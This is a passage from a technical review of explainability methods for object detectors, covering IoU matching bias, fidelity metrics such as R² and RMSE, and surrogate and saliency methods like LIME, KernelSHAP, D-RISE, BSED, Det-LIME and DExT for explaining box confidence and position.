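The limit is $w/3$ at a threshold of 0.5 and $w/7$ at a stricter threshold of 0.75. It is tighter for diagonal shifts. A square box that moves equally far sideways and down drops below 0.5 once its centre has moved by 26% of its width. The threshold allows larger errors in size, since a centred square can be 41% too wide and too tall and still match at 0.5. Boxes beyond the limit never enter the training table, and usually not the test table either, so the test does not reveal the gap.

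Because the limit is a share of the box's width, the same shift in pixels can leave a wide box matched and a narrow one unmatched. A sideways shift of 10 pixels gives a 100-pixel square an IoU of 0.82, well above the 0.5 needed for a match, but gives a 20-pixel square an IoU of only 0.33. If sideways errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 pixels for objects of every size, the 0.5 rule discards 0.8% of the boxes around 40-pixel-wide objects and 18% of those around 20-pixel-wide ones. The errors in the remaining 20-pixel boxes have a standard deviation of only 3.4 pixels. A forest trained on the matched boxes would therefore learn that narrow objects have smaller errors, even though the errors had the same distribution before matching.

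Real detectors' pixel error varies with object size. Le Jeune and Mokraoui found that, for a detector trained on the aerial image dataset DOTA, error as a share of object size grew as objects got smaller. Small objects are therefore more likely to fail the match. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) also notes that IoU tends to be higher for large objects.

Some of the discarded boxes may be good enough for people. Le Jeune and Mokraoui asked 75 participants to rate boxes from 1 to 5. Boxes around small objects received an average rating of 3.4 and boxes around large objects 2.8, although both groups had an average IoU of about 0.5.

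### When R² and pixel error disagree

Because $R^2$ depends on how much the detector's output varies, it can rank the fit for small and large shifts differently from RMSE. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the detector's shifts in the test data, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{s^2}$$

A surrogate with an RMSE of 2 pixels has an $R^2$ of 0.36 when the shifts have a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, and 0.96 when the standard deviation is 10 pixels. The RMSE is the same in both cases, but an analyst who looked only at $R^2$ would call the first fit poor and the second excellent. Adding large shifts to a test set can therefore raise $R^2$ even if the surrogate reproduces no box more accurately.

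Matching has the opposite effect, lowering $R^2$ because it narrows the spread. For the 20-pixel-wide objects above, an RMSE of 2 pixels would give an $R^2$ of 0.84 before matching and 0.66 afterwards.

Splitting the data by shift narrows the spread further. Shifts spread evenly between 0 and 5 pixels have a standard deviation of 1.4 pixels, and the same RMSE gives an $R^2$ of −0.92. Within that range, always predicting the mean would do better than the surrogate. An error of 2 pixels may still be acceptable for a large box, so a negative $R^2$ in a narrow range is not by itself a reason to reject a surrogate.

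### True shift and predicted shift

"Reliable for small shifts" can refer to shifts that really are small or to shifts that the surrogate predicts to be small. The difference is considerable when large shifts are rare. Suppose an analyst compares a surrogate with the detector on 1,000 detections:

| | Predicted small | Predicted large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly small | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| Truly large | 40 | 10 | 50 |
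| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The surrogate is right on 940 of the 950 small shifts, or 98.9%. But an engineer with no annotated images sees only the predictions, and 40 of the 980 shifts predicted to be small, or 4.1%, are large. The engineer already knew that 5% of all shifts were large, so a prediction of "small" hardly reduces the risk that the shift is large. Overall, the surrogate is right in 95% of cases, the same as always answering "small".

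Grouping by the true shift can also make the best possible surrogate look bad. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated forecasts in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). Each outcome was the sum of a part that a perfect forecaster knows and unpredictable noise, which supplied two-thirds of the variance. A deliberately bad forecaster added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the exaggerated one 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, at 1.16 against 1.35.

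In the same model, the perfect forecast averages only $y/3$ when the outcome is $y$. Similarly, if scene features explain a third of the variance in sideways error, and the errors are normally distributed around a mean of zero, the best possible surrogate will predict an average of 10 pixels for boxes that are 30 pixels off. A forest will usually predict even less. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) describes this extra shrinkage as a factor between 0 and 1, and a factor of 0.8 would reduce the 10 pixels to 8. A correction could recover those 2 pixels, but the other 20 depend on information that the features do not contain. Poor predictions for large true shifts are therefore weak evidence that the forest was built badly.

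*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping cases by predicted value and comparing that value with the group's average outcome. For a surrogate, this means checking whether detections with a predicted shift of about 3 pixels have true shifts that average about 3. A perfect forecast passes this test, while an exaggerated one fails. Counting the dangerous errors a surrogate misses, here 40 out of 50, still requires grouping by the true shift. But analysts should not choose between surrogates on that count alone, because a surrogate that predicted large shifts everywhere would miss none.

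### Why confidence scores behave differently

Confidence scores have no long tail of extreme values. With a threshold of 0.25, all reported detections score between 0.25 and 1, and a forest trained on these scores predicts within the same range. Averaging still pulls its predictions towards the middle, but its error on a reported detection cannot exceed 0.75.

Lost detections are difficult to handle because the analyst has to either leave them out or enter a score of zero. Suppose a detector gives eight of ten similar pedestrians a score of 0.6 and misses the other two. If the analyst enters zeros for the misses, the leaf predicts 0.48, which matches none of the ten. If the analyst leaves them out, it predicts 0.6, which fits the other eight but hides the failures. Tichy describes a similar problem in supermarket sales, where every item that sold no units had a forecast that was too high,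 because no forecast can be below zero. Likewise, a surrogate that predicts any score above zero for a lost detection overestimates it. It is more informative to test separately whether the surrogate predicts the loss and how well it predicts the score when the detection survives.

Lost detections matter most when conditions differ from the training data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study in which most errors by a version of Faster R-CNN were missed objects after it was moved to a new set of driving images. It also describes tests in artificial fog, where recalibrating the scores made them more trustworthy but the boxes remained less accurate than in clear weather.

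Scores also vary with the size of the box. *Visual Probing and Correction of Object Recognition Models with Interactive user feedback* (2020) found that a YOLO detector gave higher scores to objects with larger boxes. A surrogate that takes box size as an input can reproduce this trend without capturing anything else about the detector, so the analyst should also check its fit among boxes of similar size.

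Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* that detections with the same score can have different chances of being correct depending on box size. Küppers and colleagues measured a gap between score and correctness that depends on the box's position, width and height. They also cite evidence that a detector's confidence does not directly measure how well its box fits the object. A good surrogate of the score therefore cannot replace a surrogate of the box shift.

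### How to report fidelity

Analysts can expose these problems by grouping detections according to how far the box shifted relative to its size, dividing sideways shift by the width and vertical shift by the height. For a pedestrian's box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a 10-pixel shift is 25% of the width but only 10% of the height. Useful groups for sideways shift might be under 5%, 5% to 15%, 15% to 33%, and above 33%.

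Under the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the last group would contain no boxes of the correct size, so the analyst needs a lower threshold to fill it. A threshold of 0.1 allows sideways shifts of up to 82% of the width, but in a crowd it may pair a pedestrian with a neighbour's box. Somebody should therefore check these matches by eye.

The analyst should fix the group boundaries before looking at the results, because otherwise it is easy to pick boundaries that make the surrogate look more faithful than it is. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), for example, divided pedestrians into three groups by confidence score before computing any explanation.

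Two tables should report the number of detections, the RMSE, $R^2$ and the standard deviation of the shifts for each group, the first grouping detections by true shift and the second by predicted shift. Lost detections have no true shift, so they need their own row in the first table. They can go into the ordinary groups in the second, because a forest over scene features predicts a shift even for objects the detector missed. Anyone relying on predictions of a small shift should know if the detector missed another 60 objects in that group.

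The counts show which figures rest on too little data. When Gilg and colleagues recalibrated CenterNet's scores within three groups of box size and seven ranges of confidence, some combinations contained few detections or none, and the detector's average precision fell from 40.1 to 35.7. It rose to 40.4 after they gave each range the same number of detections and made further adjustments, such as interpolating between ranges. Equal numbers would work badly for box shifts, though, because splitting the 1,000 detections above into five equal groups would put the 50 large shifts in with 150 small ones. Fixed boundaries keep the large shifts separate but leave small groups with uncertain figures. The surrogate recognised 10 of the 50 large shifts, a rate of 20%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%, and a safety claim that relies on this rate needs a margin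 at least that wide.

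## Local surrogates that explain a detection by hiding parts of the image

A local surrogate fitted to copies of the photograph with parts hidden can show which parts of one particular pedestrian raised or lowered YOLOv5's score, because it gives each region its own weight. A forest fitted to scene features can show that YOLOv5 tends to give half-hidden pedestrians low scores, but it can't break down one pedestrian's score by region because the image is not among its inputs.

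### LIME

Most surrogates of this kind descend from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to explain any classifier from its inputs and outputs alone. With a detector in place of the classifier, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, usually patches of similar colour and texture.
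2. Make many copies of the image and hide a random subset of superpixels in each. Ribeiro and colleagues painted them grey and let the number of visible superpixels vary from copy to copy.
3. Run the detector on every copy and reduce its output to one number, such as the confidence score of the pedestrian in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original image.
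5. Fit a sum over the visible superpixels to those numbers, allowing only a few non-zero terms.

Let $z$ be a list of $M$ zeros and ones that records which of the $M$ superpixels are visible in a copy, and let $f(z)$ be the detector's number for that copy. The surrogate has the form

$$g(z)=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\beta_i z_i$$

and LIME selects the one that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

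where $D(z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. With $\sigma=0.25$, a copy at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.85 and a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.02.

The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero weights, and used $K=10$ in their photographic example. Trying every set of ten superpixels would take too long, so they picked ten with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak weights to zero, and then fitted the weights of those ten by least squares. A superpixel with a positive weight supports the detection, and one with a negative weight counts against it.

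A sum of superpixel effects cannot explain some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which the presence or absence of single superpixels cannot explain. Fog over a whole street scene would be a similar case for a detector. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the image. They therefore suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

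Few studies of detectors check the surrogate's fit for each image, but doing so is practical. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies LIME to networks that judge the authenticity of images. It uses 1,200 copies of each image and keeps each superpixel visible with a probability of 0.7. It then computes a distance-weighted fit for every image and uses it to interpret that image's map.

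### KernelSHAP and what Shapley values guarantee

LIME's distance weighting is a rule of thumb. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) asked which weighting would give the surrogate three properties. Local accuracy means that the intercept and the weights add up to the detector's number on the unaltered image. Missingness means that a region absent from the original image gets no weight. Consistency means that if revealing the legs raises a second detector's number at least as much as the first's, whichever other parts are visible, then the legs get at least as much weight for the second detector as for the first.

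Only one additive surrogate has all three, and its weights are Shapley values, the same quantities that Ponn and colleagues used to divide a forest's prediction among scene features. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit yields them if it has no complexity penalty and weights each copy by

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of visible superpixels. This is KernelSHAP. With ten superpixels, a copy with one hidden region has a weight of 0.1 and a copy with five hidden regions has a weight of 0.0014, about 70 times less. A copy with nine hidden regions also has a weight of 0.1, although LIME would nearly ignore it for being so far from the original. When everything is visible or everything is hidden, the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the detector exactly in those two cases.

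In a small example, an analyst divides a pedestrian into head, torso and legs, and the detector finds the pedestrian only if the torso is visible. Hiding each combination of parts gives eight copies of the image, including the one with nothing hidden. The table compares the detector's scores on these copies with those of two linear surrogates, one that weights all eight equally and one that uses the Shapley weighting.

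| Visible parts | Detector | Equal weighting | Shapley weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Head | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Legs | 0 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| Head and legs | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Torso | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Torso and legs | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Torso and head | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

Both surrogates give the torso 0.6, the head 0.2 and the legs 0.1, and they differ only in the intercept. The Shapley version is exact on the unaltered image, but its $R^2$ over the eight copies is 0.70, compared with 0.89 for equal weighting. Local accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well the surrogate predicts the copies with only some parts hidden. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes the fit as a summary of a function that need not be additive, and notes that different weightings can produce different coefficients.

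The guarantee also assumes that the fit covers every combination of visible regions, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states. Three body parts have eight combinations, but 50 superpixels have more than a thousand trillion, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of combinations and its weights are estimates.

### Reducing a detection to one number

LIME and KernelSHAP both need a single number for each altered copy of the image, but a detector returns a list of boxes. Sejr, Schneider-Kamp and Ayoub (2021), in *Surrogate Object Detection Explainer (SODEx) with YOLOv4 and LIME*, wrapped the detector in a function that makes it look like a classifier. The function runs YOLOv4 on the altered copy and finds the box of the same class that has the highest IoU with the original box. It returns that box's class score if the IoU exceeds 0.4, and zero otherwise. LIME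 then treats this function as the model to explain.

Sejr and colleagues applied SODEx to people in COCO photographs. Arms and legs often had large positive weights, while a second person standing close behind the first tended to lower the score. In every test detection, the average pixel inside the box had a larger absolute weight than the average pixel outside it. But they used only images in which a person filled between a third and two thirds of the frame, so the results are weak evidence about smaller figures, such as a pedestrian 40 pixels wide. They added this filter after a first look at the explanations, partly to make them more stable. They also wrote that they had no way to evaluate the explanations quantitatively, though they could have measured the fit of the linear surrogate, as Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested five years earlier.

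SODEx returns only the class score, so it does not register a shift in the box until the match fails. A box 40 pixels wide can move sideways by 17 pixels and still have an IoU above 0.4 with its old position. If the score stays the same, SODEx records no change.

Günder, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection*, put the box into the number. Their target is

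$$q=\mathrm{Dice}(P,G)\cdot c,\qquad \mathrm{Dice}(P,G)=\frac{2\,|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|}$$

where $P$ is the detected box, $G$ the ground-truth box and $c$ the class score. Dice is a measure of overlap that, like IoU, runs from 0 to 1. The reference here is the ground truth, so a region can get a negative weight because it pulls the box away from the correct position. With the detector's own box as the reference, the same region would get a positive weight for holding the box where it was.

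The formula determines how much a shift in the box lowers the target. If the 40-pixel-wide box starts on the ground truth and moves 10 pixels sideways with its score unchanged, its IoU falls to 0.6 and its Dice value to 0.75. A target that multiplies the score by IoU therefore drops by 40%, while the target of Günder and colleagues, which uses Dice, drops by 25%. A product also does not show which factor changed. With the Dice-based target, a value of 0.6 can come from a perfectly placed box with a score of 0.6 or from a box 10 pixels off with a score of 0.8. Separate surrogates for the score and the coordinates avoid this ambiguity.

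### Body parts, stability and masking

Günder and colleagues used body parts instead of superpixels from a segmentation algorithm. They obtained the parts from BodyPix, a model that labels each pixel of a person as one of 24 parts, such as face, torso or left hand, and merged these into coarser sets of 14, 10 or 6. Superpixels rarely have names, so an engineer can act on "the detector depends on the torso" more easily than on "the detector depends on superpixel 31".

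They compared KernelSHAP, which shows or hides each part completely, with their own sampling method. Their method draws each part's visibility from a Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.1, which concentrates the values near 0 and 1 and gives an average visibility of 67%. They wanted the average above one half because a mostly hidden pedestrian often goes undetected, and many copies with a target of zero would provide little information about individual parts. They then use ordinary linear regression to calculate a weight for each part, but these weights lack the Shapley properties.

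Günder and colleagues tested a RetinaNet trained on pedestrians from EuroCity Persons, a collection of street scenes. They took the 100 pedestrians with the largest boxes, of whom BodyPix could segment 98, and explained each detection with both 14 and 6 body parts, doubling the number of partly hidden copies from 8 up to 4,096. With Beta sampling, 64 copies per pedestrian gave weights comparable to those from much larger samples. KernelSHAP needed more copies, and in some cases its weights may not have settled at all. The torso and face mattered most throughout.

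The Beta method saves less computation than it seems to for the coarser set, because six parts have only 64 combinations. An analyst could run all of them and compute the Shapley values without sampling error, at least when the method of hiding a part always produces the same image. With 14 parts there are 16,384 combinations, so the Beta method saves a great deal of computation.

A surrogate's weights can be stable even when it fits the detector poorly. The surrogates in the table above use every possible copy, so their weights would be the same on every run, but the Shapley version predicts 0.3 for a pedestrian whose head and legs are visible, when the detector finds nothing. Günder and colleagues estimated the error of each weight by repeating the regression four times, each time on a random three-quarters of the copies, which measures how much the weights depend on the sample. They also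 compared their weights with KernelSHAP's, which they treated as the standard because they had no true explanation to compare against. They did not report $R^2$ or any other measure of how well the regression predicted $q$, so the fidelity of their surrogates is unknown.

The weights also depended on how a part was hidden. The torso had a clearly higher weight when Günder and colleagues covered it with random noise in the colours of the image than when they used inpainting, which fills the gap from its surroundings. Noise removes the torso but also adds a noisy patch, and the detector may respond to both. For LIME, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) gives the superpixel's own mean colour as the usual default and explores photorealistic fillings as an alternative. Sarpong and Commey argue that such choices are part of the definition of an attribution, and that two methods that differ in them may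 disagree without revealing anything about the model. A torso weight of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also states what replaced the torso.

Günder and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. BodyPix works poorly on distant, low-resolution pedestrians, and it cannot tell people apart in a group, so hiding one person's arm may also hide a neighbour's.

### D-RISE

D-RISE, the method behind the similarity score of Petsiuk and colleagues, also hides random parts of the image but fits no model. It starts from a coarse grid of 16 by 16 cells, makes each cell visible with a probability of one half, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. The result is a mask $M_i$ with soft edges. The detector runs on the masked image, and the mask's weight $w_i$ is the highest similarity that any candidate box reaches with the target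 detection, again the product of IoU, class similarity and objectness. If the best candidate has an IoU of 0.8 with the target, a class similarity of 0.95 and an objectness score of 0.9, then $w_i$ is 0.68. For detectors without an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN, the last factor drops out. The saliency map is the sum of all masks, each multiplied by its similarity:

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i M_i$$

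Pixels that were visible whenever the detection survived end up with high values.

The target can also be an object the detector missed. Petsiuk and colleagues used the ground-truth box of a missed backpack, and the map still highlighted its straps. This suggests that the network responded to the relevant features but lost the object at a later stage, such as non-maximum suppression.

The D-RISE paper also tests the method on a detector with a known flaw, a YOLOv3 model trained on images with a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. When the dot was moved elsewhere in a test image, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. This is good evidence that the map is faithful for one strong, compact cue, but most of what a detector relies on is weaker and more spread out.

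*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that RISE, the classifier method on which D-RISE builds, assigns each pixel the mean output over the copies in which that pixel is visible, if one ignores the soft edges. A map of this kind is therefore not a surrogate in the sense of LIME. In the three-part example, the torso gets 0.6, the head 0.4 and the legs 0.35, which add up to 1.35 although the detector's score is 0.9. A patch of pavement that has no effect on the detector would get 0.3, the average over all copies, whereas a linear surrogate would give it zero.

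The values in a D-RISE map rank pixels but do not predict how the detector's output will change when some pixels are hidden. $R^2$ compares predictions with outputs, so it doesn't apply directly. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, the mean squared difference between the change in output that an attribution implies and the change that occurs. One could compute infidelity for a D-RISE map, but the result would depend on the map's arbitrary scale, since a sum over 10,000 masks is roughly twice a sum over 5,000. Studies usually test these maps by deleting the highest-ranked pixels, which requires only the ranking.

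### Two variants: BSED and D-CLOSE

*BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023) approximates Shapley values for detectors. The value of each image patch is the mean score of the copies that show it minus the mean score of the copies that hide it. With each part visible half the time, the torso gets 0.6, the head 0.2, the legs 0.1 and the pavement zero. Values can be negative, so the map can also show regions that lower a detection's score. In one photograph, YOLOv5 missed a person but found them after Kuroki and Yamasaki masked a few pixels that had negative values.

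They repeat the calculation with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image visible and average the results, because D-RISE maps can change considerably with the visible share. For example, a small object may vanish from nearly every copy when half the image is hidden. With 6,000 masks at each level, the formula requires 24,000 detector runs, and a map took 174 seconds, compared with 47 for D-RISE on the same graphics processor.

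Exact Shapley values would add up to the score on the unaltered image, so the gap between the approximate values' sum and that score is a check on the approximation, though only for the unaltered image. Scores range from 0 to 1, and on COCO the gap averaged 0.51 with one level and 0.18 with four. Even a gap of 0.18 is large for a detection that scores 0.6.

*Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces D-CLOSE, which keeps the D-RISE similarity score but hides superpixels instead of grid cells. It segments the image at five levels of detail, from 150 to 2,400 superpixels, and uses 800 masks at each level. It divides each pixel's total score by the number of times the pixel was visible, because random masking leaves some pixels visible more often than others. With the detector YOLOX, the 4,000 runs took 70 seconds per object, compared with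 99 seconds for D-RISE with 5,000 masks. Truong and colleagues merge the five maps by adding and multiplying them in sequence, favouring fine detail. The merged values are no longer average scores, so they are even further from predicting the detector's output than D-RISE's values are.

### Det-LIME and the return to linear surrogates

Recent work has gone back to fitting a linear model. *On Thin Ice* (2025) adapted LIME to images with several detected animals, and Zhou, Johnston and Bent (2026), in *Det-LIME*, developed a similar approach for drone photographs of seals and penguins. For each animal in an altered copy, they find overlapping boxes of the same class and compute

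$$\min(p,\,0.95)\cdot(0.7+0.3\cdot\mathrm{IoU})$$

where $p$ is the confidence score. They keep the highest value for each animal and add these up, usually with equal weight. The cap of 0.95 stops one very confident detection from dominating the sum. Box position plays a small part: a 10-pixel sideways shift of a 40-pixel-wide box lowers the value by 12%, if the overlap threshold still accepts the match. Zhou and colleagues chose the constants after pilot runs.

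A single linear surrogate then explains the total for all the animals. To get a map for each animal, Zhou and colleagues multiply each superpixel's weight by the fraction of the superpixel inside the animal's box and by a factor that decreases with distance from the box's centre.

Zhou and colleagues compared the maps with those of plain LIME and two more stable versions of it. On the same 75 seals, detected by a Faster R-CNN, the brightest pixel fell inside the ground-truth box in 96% of cases, against 52% for the best competitor. On 279 penguins, detected by YOLOv9, the figures were 99% and 36%. These differences are hard to interpret, because the last step of their method pushes importance towards the centre of the detected box whatever the detector relied on. The share of important pixels inside the box was higher than the best competitor's for seals (52% against 37%) but no better for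 penguins (both about 40%). They did not test the steps separately, so it is unclear how much the surrogate contributed. Both measures depend only on where the importance lies, so a surrogate that fits the detector poorly could still score well on them.

The maps may still help find errors. When the detector mistook black ice for a seal, the map concentrated on dark, high-contrast texture within the false box. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more pictures of ice and rock to the training data.

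### Output, cost and whether the fit can be checked

| Method | Number it follows | Output | Detector runs | Can the fit be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEx | Class score of the matching box | Weight per superpixel | One per LIME sample | Yes |
| Günder and colleagues | Dice with ground truth × class score | Weight per body part | About 64 per pedestrian | Yes |
| D-RISE | IoU × class similarity × objectness | Saliency map | 5,000 per image | Not directly |
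| BSED | IoU × class score | Signed value per pixel | About 24,000 per image | Partly, from the sum of the values |
| D-CLOSE | Same as D-RISE | Saliency map | 4,000 per image | Not directly |
| Det-LIME | Capped confidence with an overlap term, summed over animals | Map built from superpixel weights | One per LIME sample | Yes, for the weights before refocusing |

Running the detector takes nearly all of the computing time, and the regression or sum of masks takes little. The same D-RISE masks work for every detection in the image, and Petsiuk and colleagues ran 5,000 of them in about 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN on a graphics processor of the time. Body-part masks are specific to one pedestrian, so at 64 copies each, a scene with 20 pedestrians needs 1,280 runs. The body-part method needs fewer runs than D-RISE for scenes with up to about 78 pedestrians.

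Checking a linear surrogate takes little extra computation. The analyst fits the surrogate to four fifths of the altered copies and compares its predictions with the detector's output on the remaining fifth. For a Shapley fit, this test should exclude the unaltered image, because the surrogate matches the detector's output on that image by construction.

The 5,000 masks and similarity scores from a D-RISE run are also enough to fit a linear model with one weight for each of the 256 grid cells, using each cell's average visibility as the input. This requires no further detector runs, and the analyst can report the surrogate's $R^2$ next to the map.

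## Explaining the position of the box separately from its confidence

Several methods that hide parts of the image multiply box overlap by a score. Suppose a pedestrian's box has an IoU of 0.9 with the ground truth and a confidence score of 0.9, so the product is 0.81. The product falls to 0.45 if either the IoU or the confidence drops to 0.5, so it doesn't show whether the detector has misplaced the pedestrian or may soon fail to detect them.

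A surrogate fitted to the product of IoU and confidence does not show which of the two each part of the object affects. Suppose that hiding the legs lowers only the IoU and hiding the head lowers only the confidence, each from 0.9 to 0.5. With both hidden, the product is 0.25. The legs and the head then both get a Shapley weight of 0.28, although they affect different quantities. A surrogate of the IoU alone would give the legs 0.4 and the head zero, a surrogate of the confidence would give the head 0.4 and the legs zero, and both would fit exactly. The surrogate of the product does not fit exactly, since it predicts 0.53 when only one of the two parts is visible and the true value is 0.45.

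Separating IoU from confidence helps, but IoU does not show which edge of the box moved or in which direction. The analyst has to explain the box's coordinates to learn that.

### Fitting a surrogate to each coordinate

*LIMEtree* (2020) notes that LIME users normally fit a separate regression for each of the top two or three classes, and the same approach works for coordinates. Let $b_k(z)$ be coordinate $k$ of the box on an altered copy $z$, and $b_k^0$ the same coordinate on the unaltered image. The target is the signed shift, and the surrogate is again a weighted sum over the visible regions:

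$$\Delta_k(z)=b_k(z)-b_k^0,\qquad g_k(z)=\beta_{k0}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\beta_{ki}z_i$$

The weights are in pixels. If the legs have a weight of 30 for the bottom edge, showing them moves that edge 30 pixels down, since image coordinates usually start at the top left. Fitting four such surrogates takes no more detector runs than fitting one, provided the analyst records both the box and the score for every copy. Measuring the shift from the ground-truth box instead would change only the intercept, because both reference boxes stay the same across all copies.

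A weighted sum can reproduce some shifts of the box only if they keep their sign. Suppose that hiding a lamp post moves the box 8 pixels to the right, hiding a bicycle moves it 8 pixels to the left, and hiding both leaves it in place. A weighted sum can reproduce the signed shifts because 8 and −8 add up to 0, but it can't reproduce the distances, because 8 and 8 don't.

The four coordinates can be either the positions of the edges or the centre, width and height. With ordinary least squares on the same copies, the weights contain the same information either way. A region's weight for the horizontal centre is the average of its weights for the left and right edges, and its weight for the width is the difference between them. These relationships no longer hold if Lasso picks a different set of regions for each target.

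The choice between edge coordinates and centre and size affects how easy the result is to read. When hiding the legs raises the bottom edge of the box by 30 pixels, only one edge coordinate changes, whereas the centre moves up by 15 pixels and the height shrinks by 30. When the whole box moves sideways, centre and size give the simpler description because only the horizontal centre changes.

The choice of box coordinates also affects the reported fit. A box might slide sideways with a standard deviation of 10 pixels while its width varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. A surrogate that predicts the slide perfectly but none of the variation in width would have an $R^2$ of 0.998 for the left and right edges and zero for the width. An analyst who cares about size should therefore report the fit for size directly.

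### Lost detections

An analyst can assign a large shift to copies in which the detector loses the pedestrian, as Padmanabhan and colleagues did in their stricter test setting, but the fit then mostly reflects the invented value. If 20% of the copies lose the detection and count as shifts of 100 pixels, while the shifts of the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, a surrogate that predicts only the losses reaches an $R^2$ of 0.996 without explaining any of the variation among the surviving boxes. The sign of the invented shift is also arbitrary, because a lost box has no direction of movement.

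Another option is to fit one surrogate to the box coordinates, using only the copies where the detection survives, and a separate surrogate to whether it survives. This separates position from survival but can leave some weights undefined. If the detector misses the pedestrian whenever the torso is hidden, the torso is visible in every surviving copy, and the regression cannot estimate its effect on the box. The analyst should then report that the detection depends on the torso being visible, not that the torso has no effect on position.

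An analyst with access to the detector's raw output can instead follow one candidate box through all the copies, as Padmanabhan and colleagues did in their other setting. But training usually penalises coordinate errors only for candidates assigned to an object, so a candidate's position may mean little once its score has fallen close to zero.

### DExT: a map for each edge

Most published explanations of box position are saliency maps computed from gradients. A gradient measures how fast an output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Computing it requires access to the network, but far fewer runs than hiding regions of the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues used DExT to compute five maps for each detection, one for the class and one for each edge of the box. They first converted the detector's internal offsets to image coordinates, so that each edge map refers to the edge's position in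 the image.

The study applied four gradient methods to three detectors, SSD512, Faster R-CNN and EfficientDet-D0. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, which gives cleaner maps. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The other two methods combine each of these with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image to reduce noise.

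To test the maps, Padmanabhan and colleagues removed or restored the highest-ranked pixels first and tracked seven effects: the class probability, the IoU with the original box, the distance the box moved, the horizontal and vertical positions of its top-left corner, its width, and its height. They measured each effect for both removal and restoration, using two ways of following the box, which gives 28 measures.

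None of the four methods explained both class and position well for all three detectors. Scores were similar across the four edges. For Faster R-CNN, the edge maps showed a checkerboard pattern and did poorly when pixels were removed, which suggests they were not faithful to its box predictions. EfficientDet-D0's maps sometimes highlighted the side of the object that matched the edge being explained. Its maps looked best, but SSD512 had better overall test scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that SSD's simpler architecture may be the reason and call for more experiments.

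Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad did best overall, although it ranked first only for SSD512 and second for the other two detectors. Integrated gradients without SmoothGrad came last for every detector. The 52 survey participants also preferred the SmoothGrad versions, but they judged which explanation looked better, and people cannot see from a map whether the detector relied on the marked pixels.

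Padmanabhan and colleagues used IoU rather than pixel shifts for most comparisons because IoU has the same scale as the class probability. They recommend that others look at both for each coordinate. They also measured how many pixels a box moved when they removed the marked pixels, but the maps did not predict that distance, so the tests cannot provide an RMSE or $R^2$ for the shift.

*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) also produces a map for each coordinate, in about 2 milliseconds per map. It keeps only positive influences, so the meaning of a map depends on how the detector expresses its coordinates. In the detector FCOS, a larger value for any edge means a larger box, so the maps highlight regions that expand the box. In ordinary image coordinates, a larger value for the left edge moves that edge to the right, so its map would highlight regions that shrink the box.

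### Reducing the box to its diagonal or slope

Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) studied box position in driving scenes in *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods*. They describe their work as the first to focus on explaining box coordinates, though DExT had appeared more than a year earlier. They trained Faster R-CNN detectors on KITTI, which contains driving images, and on Pascal VOC, which contains general photographs. They also trained a version only to place boxes, not to classify objects.

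Their main gradient method was Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network and needs a single output number. They tried the length of the box's diagonal and the diagonal's slope. For a box of width $w$ and height $h$, these are

$$\sqrt{w^2+h^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{h}{w}$$

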